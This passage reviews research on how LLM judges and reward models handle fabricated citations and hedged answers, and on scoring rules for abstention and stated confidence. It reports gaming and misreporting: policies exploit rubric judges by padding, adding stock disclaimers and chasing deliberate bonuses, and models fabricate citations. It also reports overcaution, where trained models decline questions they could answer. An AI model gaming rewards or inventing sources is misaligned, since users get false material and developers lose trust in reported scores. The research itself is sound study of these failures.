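In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompting could stop three more recent models from favouring fake citations. They took 500 questions about common misconceptions, added fabricated references and scholarly language to the wrong answers, and asked the judges to pick the correct answer from each pair. In one condition, they warned the judges that references and academic language don't make an answer more correct. In another, the judge first gave a verdict, then criticised it for signs of bias and decided again.

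| Judge | Standard instructions | With a warning | After self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With standard instructions, Gemma performed at about chance level. Of the seven biases Yin and colleagues tested, all three judges did worst on authority.

The test has no condition with unaltered answers, so it can't show how much the fake references reduced the judges' accuracy. The researchers had also rewritten the correct answers to sound casual or unsure, which may have made the judges less likely to choose them. In another test, they made the wrong answers sound certain and the correct ones tentative, without adding references. The judges still chose correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time, which suggests that tone was not the main problem. Both tests drew questions from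 the same source, though not necessarily the same questions, so the fake references probably account for most of the difference in accuracy.

Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong with standard instructions. The warning corrected 62 of these errors, and self-criticism only 28. When self-criticism failed, the judge typically identified the reference as fabricated and the claim as false, but still reported no bias in its earlier choice, on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question.

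In one case, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in The Lancet had confirmed. The wrong answer was that the paper documented a link between vaccination and autism. The judge's critique mentioned that the journal had retracted the paper and that Wakefield had committed fraud, but the judge still chose this answer, on the ground that it responded to the question more directly.

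The warning's success should be interpreted cautiously because every wrong answer in this test had a citation and no correct answer did. A judge that always chose the answer without a citation would score 100 per cent. The warning told judges to disregard references, so it would presumably also remove the credit for the real penicillin paper in answer A. The test can't reveal this drawback because it contains no supporting citations. It shows that a sentence or two of instruction can get judges to give citations less weight, which is easier than getting them to give citations the right weight.

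Warnings don't always have much effect, either. When Hou and colleagues told their four judges not to let an answer's length influence them, at least 97 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same.

### Citations in the prompt

Citations can also affect models when they answer questions rather than judge answers. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Some claims came with a real citation, some with a fabricated one, and some with none. Another language model, given the correct labels, then marked whether each response contained an error.

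Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised every model's error rate. The increase ranged from 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT 5.4 mini's error rate on true claims rose from 17.6 to 37.3 per cent.

Fabricated citations seem to have made some models more likely to reject any claim that came with one. They increased errors on true claims most in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and reduced these models' errors on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points. Deference to authority doesn't fit this pattern, because it should make a model more willing to accept true claims. It does fit the results for three other models, whose errors on false claims rose by up to 4.6 points.

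Real citations raised errors on true claims too, in six of the seven models, by 2.8 to 15.6 points. The test's design may explain part of this. The researchers had no academic sources for the general-knowledge claims, so they used real citations from the other fields, which did not match the claims. A medical paper attached to a claim about a film, for example, would be a good reason for suspicion.

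These figures show that an unsupported citation can make some models more likely to accept a claim and others less likely, so a developer can't assume that a new judge will treat citations as the previous one did. None of the models was comparing answers, however, so the figures don't measure how much credit a reward model would give a citation.

The journal's prestige made little difference. Khurana and colleagues sorted their fabricated citations into four levels of prestige, and error rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between levels, with no consistent order. The citation's format mattered more, with error rates varying by 4 to 17 points across formats. In most models, error rates were highest or second highest when the claim opened with its source and lowest when the citation was just a name and a year.

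## Hedging: penalties, blanket credit and scoring rules

Judges often give undeserved credit for citations, whereas reward models tend to lower the score for hedges, even when the doubt is justified. A developer can't correct this by adding points for every hedge, because the policy would then hedge everything.

### The penalty for hedging

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They used questions about the capitals of countries and varied the phrase that introduced the answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements corresponds to a predicted probability of more than 99 per cent that people prefer the plain one.

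The human choices behind this reward model were much less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of the texts that people rejected and 4.47 per cent of those they chose. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty, but these figures don't account for which texts were correct. When they asked nine language models to express their certainty, 32 per cent of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53 per cent of those that expressed confidence. An annotator who marks down a hedged answer may therefore simply be choosing the answer more likely to be correct.

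Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this ambiguity by having reward models score the same answer twice. One copy ended with a random confidence score between 7 and 10 out of 10, and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score, whether people had preferred or rejected the answer. Leng and colleagues also found that language models trained with human preferences gave mostly high confidence scores on commonsense questions, while earlier versions of the same models gave a wider range.

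The problem persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and the one that led RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They took questions with known answers and wrote each answer in two ways, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In their view, a reward model that is competent on a subject should rank the four possibilities in this order:

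right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

The table shows how often each reward model preferred a hedged right answer to an unhedged wrong one. The last two columns give how many percentage points of accuracy were lost by hedging the right answer, averaged over the four question sets. "After correction" means after Fein and colleagues repaired the models.

| Reward model | School mathematics | Academic subjects | Factual questions | Mixed reasoning | Loss from hedging | Loss after correction |
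|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 32% | 46% | 40% | 42% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 25% | 31% | 24% | 32% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 47% | 56% | 63% | 47% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 35% | 57% | 78% | 39% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 27% | 46% | 67% | 43% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the reward model preferred the plain wrong answer more often than the hedged right one. OpenAssistant's accuracy fell the least, but it had little room to fall because it was already close to chance on plain answers.

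Most of these reward models penalised hedges almost as much on questions they got wrong as on questions they got right, where the penalty might be justified. Skywork-Llama scored the plain form of the right answer above the hedged form in 93 to 100 per cent of cases when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and in 87 to 100 per cent when it hadn't. AllenAI's model separated the two cases better on the factual questions, where the figures were 85 and 24 per cent. The study tested only one hedge, so milder wording might lower the score less.

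To repair the models, Fein and colleagues averaged each model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones. They took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging, and removed that component from every answer's activations before the model scored it. This nearly eliminated the loss without lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2. The repaired models still scored plain answers higher on questions they ranked correctly. On questions they ranked wrongly, they scored the hedged form of the right answer above the plain form in 18 of the 20 combinations. The penalty for hedging seems to have hidden some useful information about where the reward models were unreliable.

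### A bonus for every hedge

Removing the penalty for hedging is safer than replacing it with a bonus, and a rubric item for disclaimers is effectively a bonus. Zhou and colleagues designed a game that helps show why. Players see an AI agent's answers to difficult questions about capital cities. They gain a point for relying on a right answer, lose one for relying on a wrong answer, and score nothing for looking it up. When players saw only the opening words of each answer, they relied on plain statements nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. They looked up about 90 per cent of the hedged answers.

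Suppose a policy gets 70 of 100 answers right and hedges 10 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. A player who relies on every plain answer and looks up every hedged one gains 60 points and loses 10, for a score of 50. If a bonus then leads the policy to hedge all 100 answers, the same player looks everything up and scores 0. A player who ignores the hedges and relies on every answer scores 40, the same as if the policy had never hedged.

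Giving the bonus only for hedges on wrong answers doesn't help, because the policy would still lose nothing by hedging every time. The reward also needs a penalty for hedging right answers. If a hedge earns b points on a wrong answer and loses k points on a right one, hedging raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below b / (b + k), much like the threshold for citations that may fail. If b equals k, hedging helps only when the answer is more likely wrong than right.

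Too much hedging may do less lasting harm than too little. In one version of the game, the agent hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds, and in another it expressed certainty about five wrong ones. In the version with unnecessary hedges, players' rate of correct decisions rose from 66 per cent in the early rounds to 98 per cent once the agent became reliable. In the overconfident version, it rose only from 76 to 86 per cent. However, each version had only 25 players, and a blanket bonus would produce far more than five unnecessary hedges.

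Refusing to answer is the extreme form of hedging, and training can produce too much of it. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used R-Tuning, a method that trains a model on example answers rather than rewards. They identified training questions that a model failed in all of 256 attempts, and fine-tuned it to reply "I don't know" to them. Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without access to search results correctly answered 22.7 per cent of questions across four sets. Afterwards, it answered 9.8 per cent correctly and 11.3 per cent incorrectly, and declined about 79 per cent, so it was declining many questions that it could have answered.

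### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Verifiable rewards discourage hedging even without a rule against it, because they score a wrong guess no lower than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam that deducts nothing for wrong answers. If two models know the same facts, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that admits uncertainty.

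Accuracy scores on real tests also favor guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, which can therefore encourage a model to guess even if its training reward is better designed.

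The classic remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, subtract L points for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds L / (1 + L), which is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1, 75 per cent for a penalty of 3 and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9. Because the right threshold depends on the stakes, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question.

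They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple method in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

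Stating the penalty did not by itself make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the extra check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports even less caution on standard benchmarks, where frontier models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time and were wrong more than 10 per cent of the time, despite explicit instructions and warnings of severe penalties. Developers may therefore have to change the training reward as well as the instructions.

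### Rewarding "I don't know"

Wei and colleagues made this change by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their training algorithm compares several answers to the same question. If one answer in a group is wrong and another is "I don't know", a two-way reward gives both the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the difference. The three-way reward scores "I don't know" higher, so abstaining becomes more likely.

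The table gives average results over four question sets for models trained with each reward.

| Model and setting | Two-way reward: right | Two-way: wrong | Three-way reward: right | Three-way: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, no search results | 28.6% | 70.6% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| Llama 8B, no search results | 36.7% | 63.3% | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen 7B, with search results | 47.9% | 50.1% | 37.6% | 14.6% |
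| Llama 8B, with search results | 52.2% | 47.7% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by 29 to 58 percentage points and right answers by 6 to 10. For Llama with search results, wrong answers fell by 28.9 points and right ones by 7.8. Judging by these net changes, about a fifth of the additional abstentions replaced right answers. That is consistent with the reward rule, which makes abstaining worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 50 per cent. Users who prefer a doubtful answer to none may still regret losing those right answers.

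The size of the reward for abstaining controls this trade-off. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, especially in larger models.

According to Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, a heavier penalty for errors can train a policy to stop answering. If a policy is right 40 per cent of the time and the penalty is 3, answering everything earns an average of 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 per question. Training therefore lowers the policy's general tendency to answer, even on questions where it is usually right. As the policy answers less often, it gets less feedback from right answers that could reverse the trend. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve seems to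 show progress even though the policy is answering fewer questions.

The divergence penalty does little to prevent this. If the original model answered 88 per cent of questions, the divergence for never answering is only ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With a β of 0.05, the penalty is about 0.1 points per question, much less than the policy gains by not answering. The pull back towards the original model also weakens as the chance of answering approaches zero.

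Some training algorithms also distort the penalty by dividing rewards by their spread within each group of answers. If all but one of the replies in a group are abstentions, this division cancels the size of the penalty and leaves only its sign. A penalty of 4.5 should make the policy answer only when its confidence is above 82 per cent, but in such a group it works like a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50 per cent.

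In Che and colleagues' tests, a penalty for errors took no more than ten training steps to make a language model with 1.5 billion parameters stop answering questions it could still solve. They tested a larger model only once, at 7 billion parameters, and it eventually began to recover. Their proofs also cover only simplified policies. Wei and colleagues' Qwen model did not stop answering. Without search results, it still attempted 34 per cent of the questions in the set it was trained on, although before training it had been wrong more often than right. The penalty in that study was only 1, which may have helped.

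### Scoring stated confidence

A three-way reward leaves the policy with a choice between a flat answer and none. If it answers one question with a 55 per cent chance of being right and another with a 95 per cent chance, the reader can't tell which is safer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a policy to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with every answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

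R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a long-established measure of the accuracy of forecasts. It is an example of a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

To see why, let p be the chance that the answer is right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is therefore

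p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. For an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the possible rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

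The rewards follow the order that Fein and colleagues recommend. A confident right answer gets the highest reward, followed by a right answer at 0.5, a wrong answer at 0.5 and a confident wrong answer. Hedging a right answer always lowers the reward, as in answer E about Fleming. But a policy that is often wrong on such questions makes up the loss on answers like F, so hedging raises the total reward over many questions when the doubt is real.

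The rule rewards a policy for distinguishing its safer answers from its doubtful ones, so hedging every answer equally is no longer the best strategy. Suppose a policy has a 90 per cent chance of being right on half its questions and a 50 per cent chance on the rest. If it states a confidence of 0.7 every time, it is perfectly calibrated overall and its average reward is 0.49. If it states 0.9 and 0.5 where they apply, its average reward is 0.53.

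Under this rule, a policy does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the policy reports its confidence honestly, while an answer the policy knows to be wrong earns 0 if it states zero confidence.

Some proper scoring rules lack this property. The logarithmic score adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score higher, at 0. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so its penalty can outweigh the single point for being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with bounded proper scoring rules, as long as the reward for correctness is large enough.

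They tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of these paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares the original model with versions trained on correctness alone or with RLCR. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets | Discrimination on six other sets |
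|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence much more informative with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained on correctness alone seems to have claimed near certainty every time, since its calibration errors match its shares of wrong answers (37 and 46 per cent). On mathematics problems, which had no information missing, RLCR's calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for training on correctness alone.

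The comparison somewhat favors RLCR, because training on correctness alone didn't involve a confidence score. Damani and colleagues therefore also trained a separate classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. Its calibration error was fairly close to RLCR's, at 0.07 on the original questions and 0.24 on the other sets, although its discrimination on the other sets was only 0.58. RLCR's calibration error on those sets was still large, at 0.21, so calibration learned on one kind of question evidently doesn't fully transfer to another.

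Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward as a remedy for collapse. The policy has to answer every question and state its confidence, so it can't avoid the penalty by declining to answer. The developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold. A medical service might show only answers with a confidence above 0.9, while a quiz app might accept 0.5, and neither would need to retrain the policy.

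### When there is no single number to check

Like other verifiable rewards, these need a known answer, which many open-ended questions don't have. Damani and colleagues checked whether the policy's answers to the two-paragraph questions matched the correct ones word for word. Wei and colleagues had another language model compare their policy's answers with reference answers.

Leng and colleagues' methods can do without a known answer because they use the reward model's opinion instead. In one method, they fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on answers that people had chosen and low confidence on answers that people had rejected. On a set of school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this reward had a calibration error 6.4 points lower than after ordinary RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Their other method leaves the reward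 model alone and adjusts its score r for an answer with stated confidence s, between 0 and 1:

adjusted score = r + 2(r − average score)(s − 0.5)

High confidence increases the reward for an answer that scores above the recent average and reduces it for one that scores below. The formula is linear in s, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. A policy gets the most reward by stating complete certainty whenever its expected score is even slightly above average. In both methods, confidence also depends on the reward model's score rather than on whether the answer is true. If the reward model scores answer D highly because of its imaginary Lancet article, the policy will learn to be confident about that answer.

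Words are harder to score than numbers because people interpret them differently. Under the RLCR formula, a right answer introduced by "possibly" would earn 0.31 if the word is read as 17 per cent and 0.99 if it is read as 89 per cent, the ends of the range mentioned earlier. According to Ulmer and colleagues, the meaning also depends on the subject, since people take "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, even if both are equally common. Asking for numbers avoids some of these problems, but numbers can make a policy's confidence look more precise than it is, and readers who are less comfortable with numbers may misunderstand them.

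Confidence is harder to score in long answers. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36 per cent. A stated confidence of 0.36 would be accurate, but the reader couldn't work out from it which claims to check. The developer could score each claim separately, but would then have to decide how to combine the scores. Under the RLCR formula, a claim with probability p of being true scores p² on average if the policy reports its confidence honestly. That is never negative, so adding up the scores rewards padding. Ten claims with a 30 per cent chance of being true would score 0.9 in total, more than the 0.81 for a single claim with a 90 per cent chance. Averaging the scores removes that incentive, but the policy can then raise its average by leaving out any claim it is less sure of, including one that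 the reader needs.

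## What training on these features does to a model

A rubric that adds up points for content rewards padding. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. In the medical run they studied most closely, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubric score rose too, but judges who didn't have the rubric rated the answers as worse than before.

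A rubric score can rise without the answers improving for two reasons. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria but get worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure. The experiments separate these two reasons.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

The researchers trained the model twice in each field, changing only the judge that supplied the reward. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science.

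Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39% early on, 65% by the end | 63% early on, 75% by the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

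By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's new credits were for criteria it hadn't met, according to the panel. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same trend, so a more capable policy doesn't make up for a weak judge.

Training with the weak judge still improved the policy somewhat. Its score on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics rose from 0.214 to 0.293 in the first 200 steps, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it finished at 0.316. A developer who watched only the training judge's score would have seen no reason to stop at step 200, because that score was highest at or near the end of every run.

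Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36 per cent, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a multi-part requirement. In 35 per cent, it credited something the answer did not state, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

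The first of these mistakes matters most for citations. The criterion "Cites a source that supports the claim" has two parts, and a judge who checks only for a source is treating it as a presence criterion. The made-up Lancet article in answer D would then earn full credit, even though the rubric's author tried to rule out such citations.

The panel can also be wrong. Its members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as the strong judge did, scoring around 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. But the researchers counted a credit as a mistake only when all three members rejected it, and the decline on HealthBench, where a different model did the grading, supports the same conclusion.

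### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't enforce a criterion that isn't in the rubric. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel's three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

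The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, as one would expect if the policy had learned to include whatever the rubric might list. The share of presence criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, and these criteria carried most of the weight. For criteria that forbid something or require the judge to check correctness, the share fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

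The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. The trained model satisfied 60.4 per cent of the criteria for these disclaimers, up from 25.6 per cent. Like a blanket hedge, a stock disclaimer can earn credit on every answer. But the safety rating fell slightly over the same period. That rating also covers dangerous advice, so the disclaimers may have helped a little while something else got worse.

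The fall in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than less reliable claims. Judges were told to count false claims, giving a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 1 for five or more false claims. They were also told to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A policy that writes nearly three times as much will do worse on this scale even if each claim is as reliable as before.

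The researchers tracked answers to the same questions through training and compared the number of presence criteria each answer satisfied with the claims it contained. Answers that satisfied more criteria tended to contain more claims in total (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). So the policy may have been making more claims with about the same accuracy. Readers of the longer answers would still come across more false claims and have more text to search for the claim they needed.

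The evidence that the presence criteria caused all this is only correlational. Nobody trained a second policy on the same rubrics with the weights rebalanced, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as a next step. On HealthBench, where presence criteria make up a smaller share of the weight, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the idea that the presence criteria are responsible, but the drop could also be small because HealthBench has different questions and the policy hadn't trained on its rubrics. The researchers also had the computing budget for only one training run per setting.

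### Adding a worthless bonus on purpose

Varying the reward itself gives stronger evidence. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on a reward with a deliberate flaw:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the chosen feature, otherwise 0)

The researchers tested each of four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format) on instruction-following tasks and health tasks. In six of the eight cases, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell.

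The table shows how the policies performed on a test of the skill they had trained on. A dash marks the two cases in which the policy never exploited the bonus.

| Training reward | Health test | Instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Rubric score plus bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Rubric score plus bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |
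| Rubric score plus bonus for blessings | 43.2 | – |
| Rubric score plus bonus for a fixed format | – | 27.3 |

On the health test, the bonuses for words and blessings cancelled most of the benefit of training. With the bonus for self-praise, the model did worse on both tests than it had before training. Because only the bonus differed between runs, these losses are much better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations with presence criteria.

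Policies also began exploiting some features much sooner than others. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature correlated with good answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and the policies took about 460 to 480 steps to begin exploiting it. Particular words and blessings were about equally common in both, and exploitation began after 68 to 116 steps. If citations follow the same pattern, a policy could begin exploiting a bonus for them early, because they usually accompany good answers. The correlation that makes citations attractive as a proxy would also help the policy discover the bonus.

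How easily a policy can produce the feature also matters. Once a policy began earning the bonus, the feature usually spread quickly. The fixed format was an exception, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66 per cent of the time even when asked to, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. A footnote or an "I think" is presumably fairly easy to produce. But none of the features in this experiment was a citation or a hedge, and a 0.5 bonus for blessings is cruder than anything a developer would choose.

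The same decline can happen without an artificial bonus. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the trained model's answers to questions from outside the training data. In medicine, the two scores rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2 per cent and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent by step 600.

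Yang and colleagues point out that a merely lenient judge would score every answer too high by a similar amount, which could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They also found that the late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every late answer reached the length limit.

These runs provide limited evidence about citations. At step 600, the policy was earning almost full marks on its training rubrics, but the stronger judge passed only 0.5 per cent of the science criteria classified as being about citations, so the policy had not learned to satisfy those criteria.

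### Fabricated citations before and after training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on citations. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. The study uses 900 questions that Naboulsi wrote to call for a source, divided equally between American federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions concern well-known works; a third concern real but obscure works with fewer than 50 citations, which a model is unlikely to remember; and a third have no correct source, so any citation given in reply is fabricated.

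Naboulsi put these questions to twelve checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in its training. They came from three open models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, trained further with a recipe called Tülu 3, and OLMo 2. Each had a base version, trained only to predict text, and three post-trained versions from later stages. In the first of these stages, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In the next, direct preference optimization (DPO), training uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers to make the chosen kind more likely. The last stage for the Tülu models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

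Each model answered every question under several prompts. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Prompt | Base versions | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| The question plus a request for at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

The post-trained models' fabrication rate more than doubled when the prompt asked for citations. The base models' rate fell, but mainly because they mostly stopped citing anything. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, and one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model, with its rate rising from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent. The post-trained models' rate still rose, from 35.2 to 74.9 per cent.

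A request for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for mistakes. Naboulsi therefore included a prompt that asked for a thorough answer of similar length but didn't mention sources. The post-trained models fabricated a citation in about 45 per cent of answers to this prompt, compared with 74 per cent when asked for citations, so the request for sources had an effect beyond that of length.

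These figures correct for errors in an automatic database check. The original plan accepted every citation the check had marked as real, but Naboulsi found that the check was often wrong and had those citations examined again. Under the original plan, the post-trained models' rate rises to 57.2 per cent rather than 73.7, and the gap between the citation prompt and the length prompt is 13 points rather than 28, but the conclusions are the same.

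Post-training raised fabrication about as steeply on questions about well-known works as on questions about obscure ones, contrary to the main prediction about training. Naboulsi expected the sharpest rise on obscure works, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it. On these questions, the rate rose from 4.8 per cent in base versions to 56.7 per cent in the final ones. Using fifteen checkpoints instead of twelve raised the study's chance of detecting an effect of the expected size from 73 to 83 per cent, but it still found none, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

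This failure doesn't rule out reward hacking. A judge that credits every citation without checking it rewards citations equally on every question, so the policy is trained to cite everywhere. Fabrication should still be less common on famous works, where a model has real references to cite. The similar rise there suggests that these models either couldn't reliably recall even famous sources or added invented ones alongside them.

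### Other explanations for the rise

Much of the increase appears before any reward or preference data is used. Compared with the base versions, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 17 times as high after DPO, and still 17 times as high in the final versions. On a logarithmic scale, about four fifths of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. A model that imitates answers full of citations can learn what citations look like without learning where they come from, even if no judge rewards it for citing. The people who chose the examples may have liked well-sourced answers, but that preference would have reached the model through the examples, not through a reward model's score. DPO is the stage at which a preference for citations could have had a direct effect, and the further increase there is consistent with one.

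The models also cited more often as training went on. The table shows the share of answers with at least one citation, across all prompts.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with Tülu 3 | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with Tülu 3 | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

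An answer without citations can't contain a fabricated one, and each citation added is another chance for one to appear. If 40 per cent of a model's citations were fabricated, independently of one another, then 40 per cent of answers with one citation would include a fabrication, and 78 per cent of answers with three. So when a model cites more, the share of its answers that include a fabrication can rise sharply even if it is no more likely than before to invent any particular reference.

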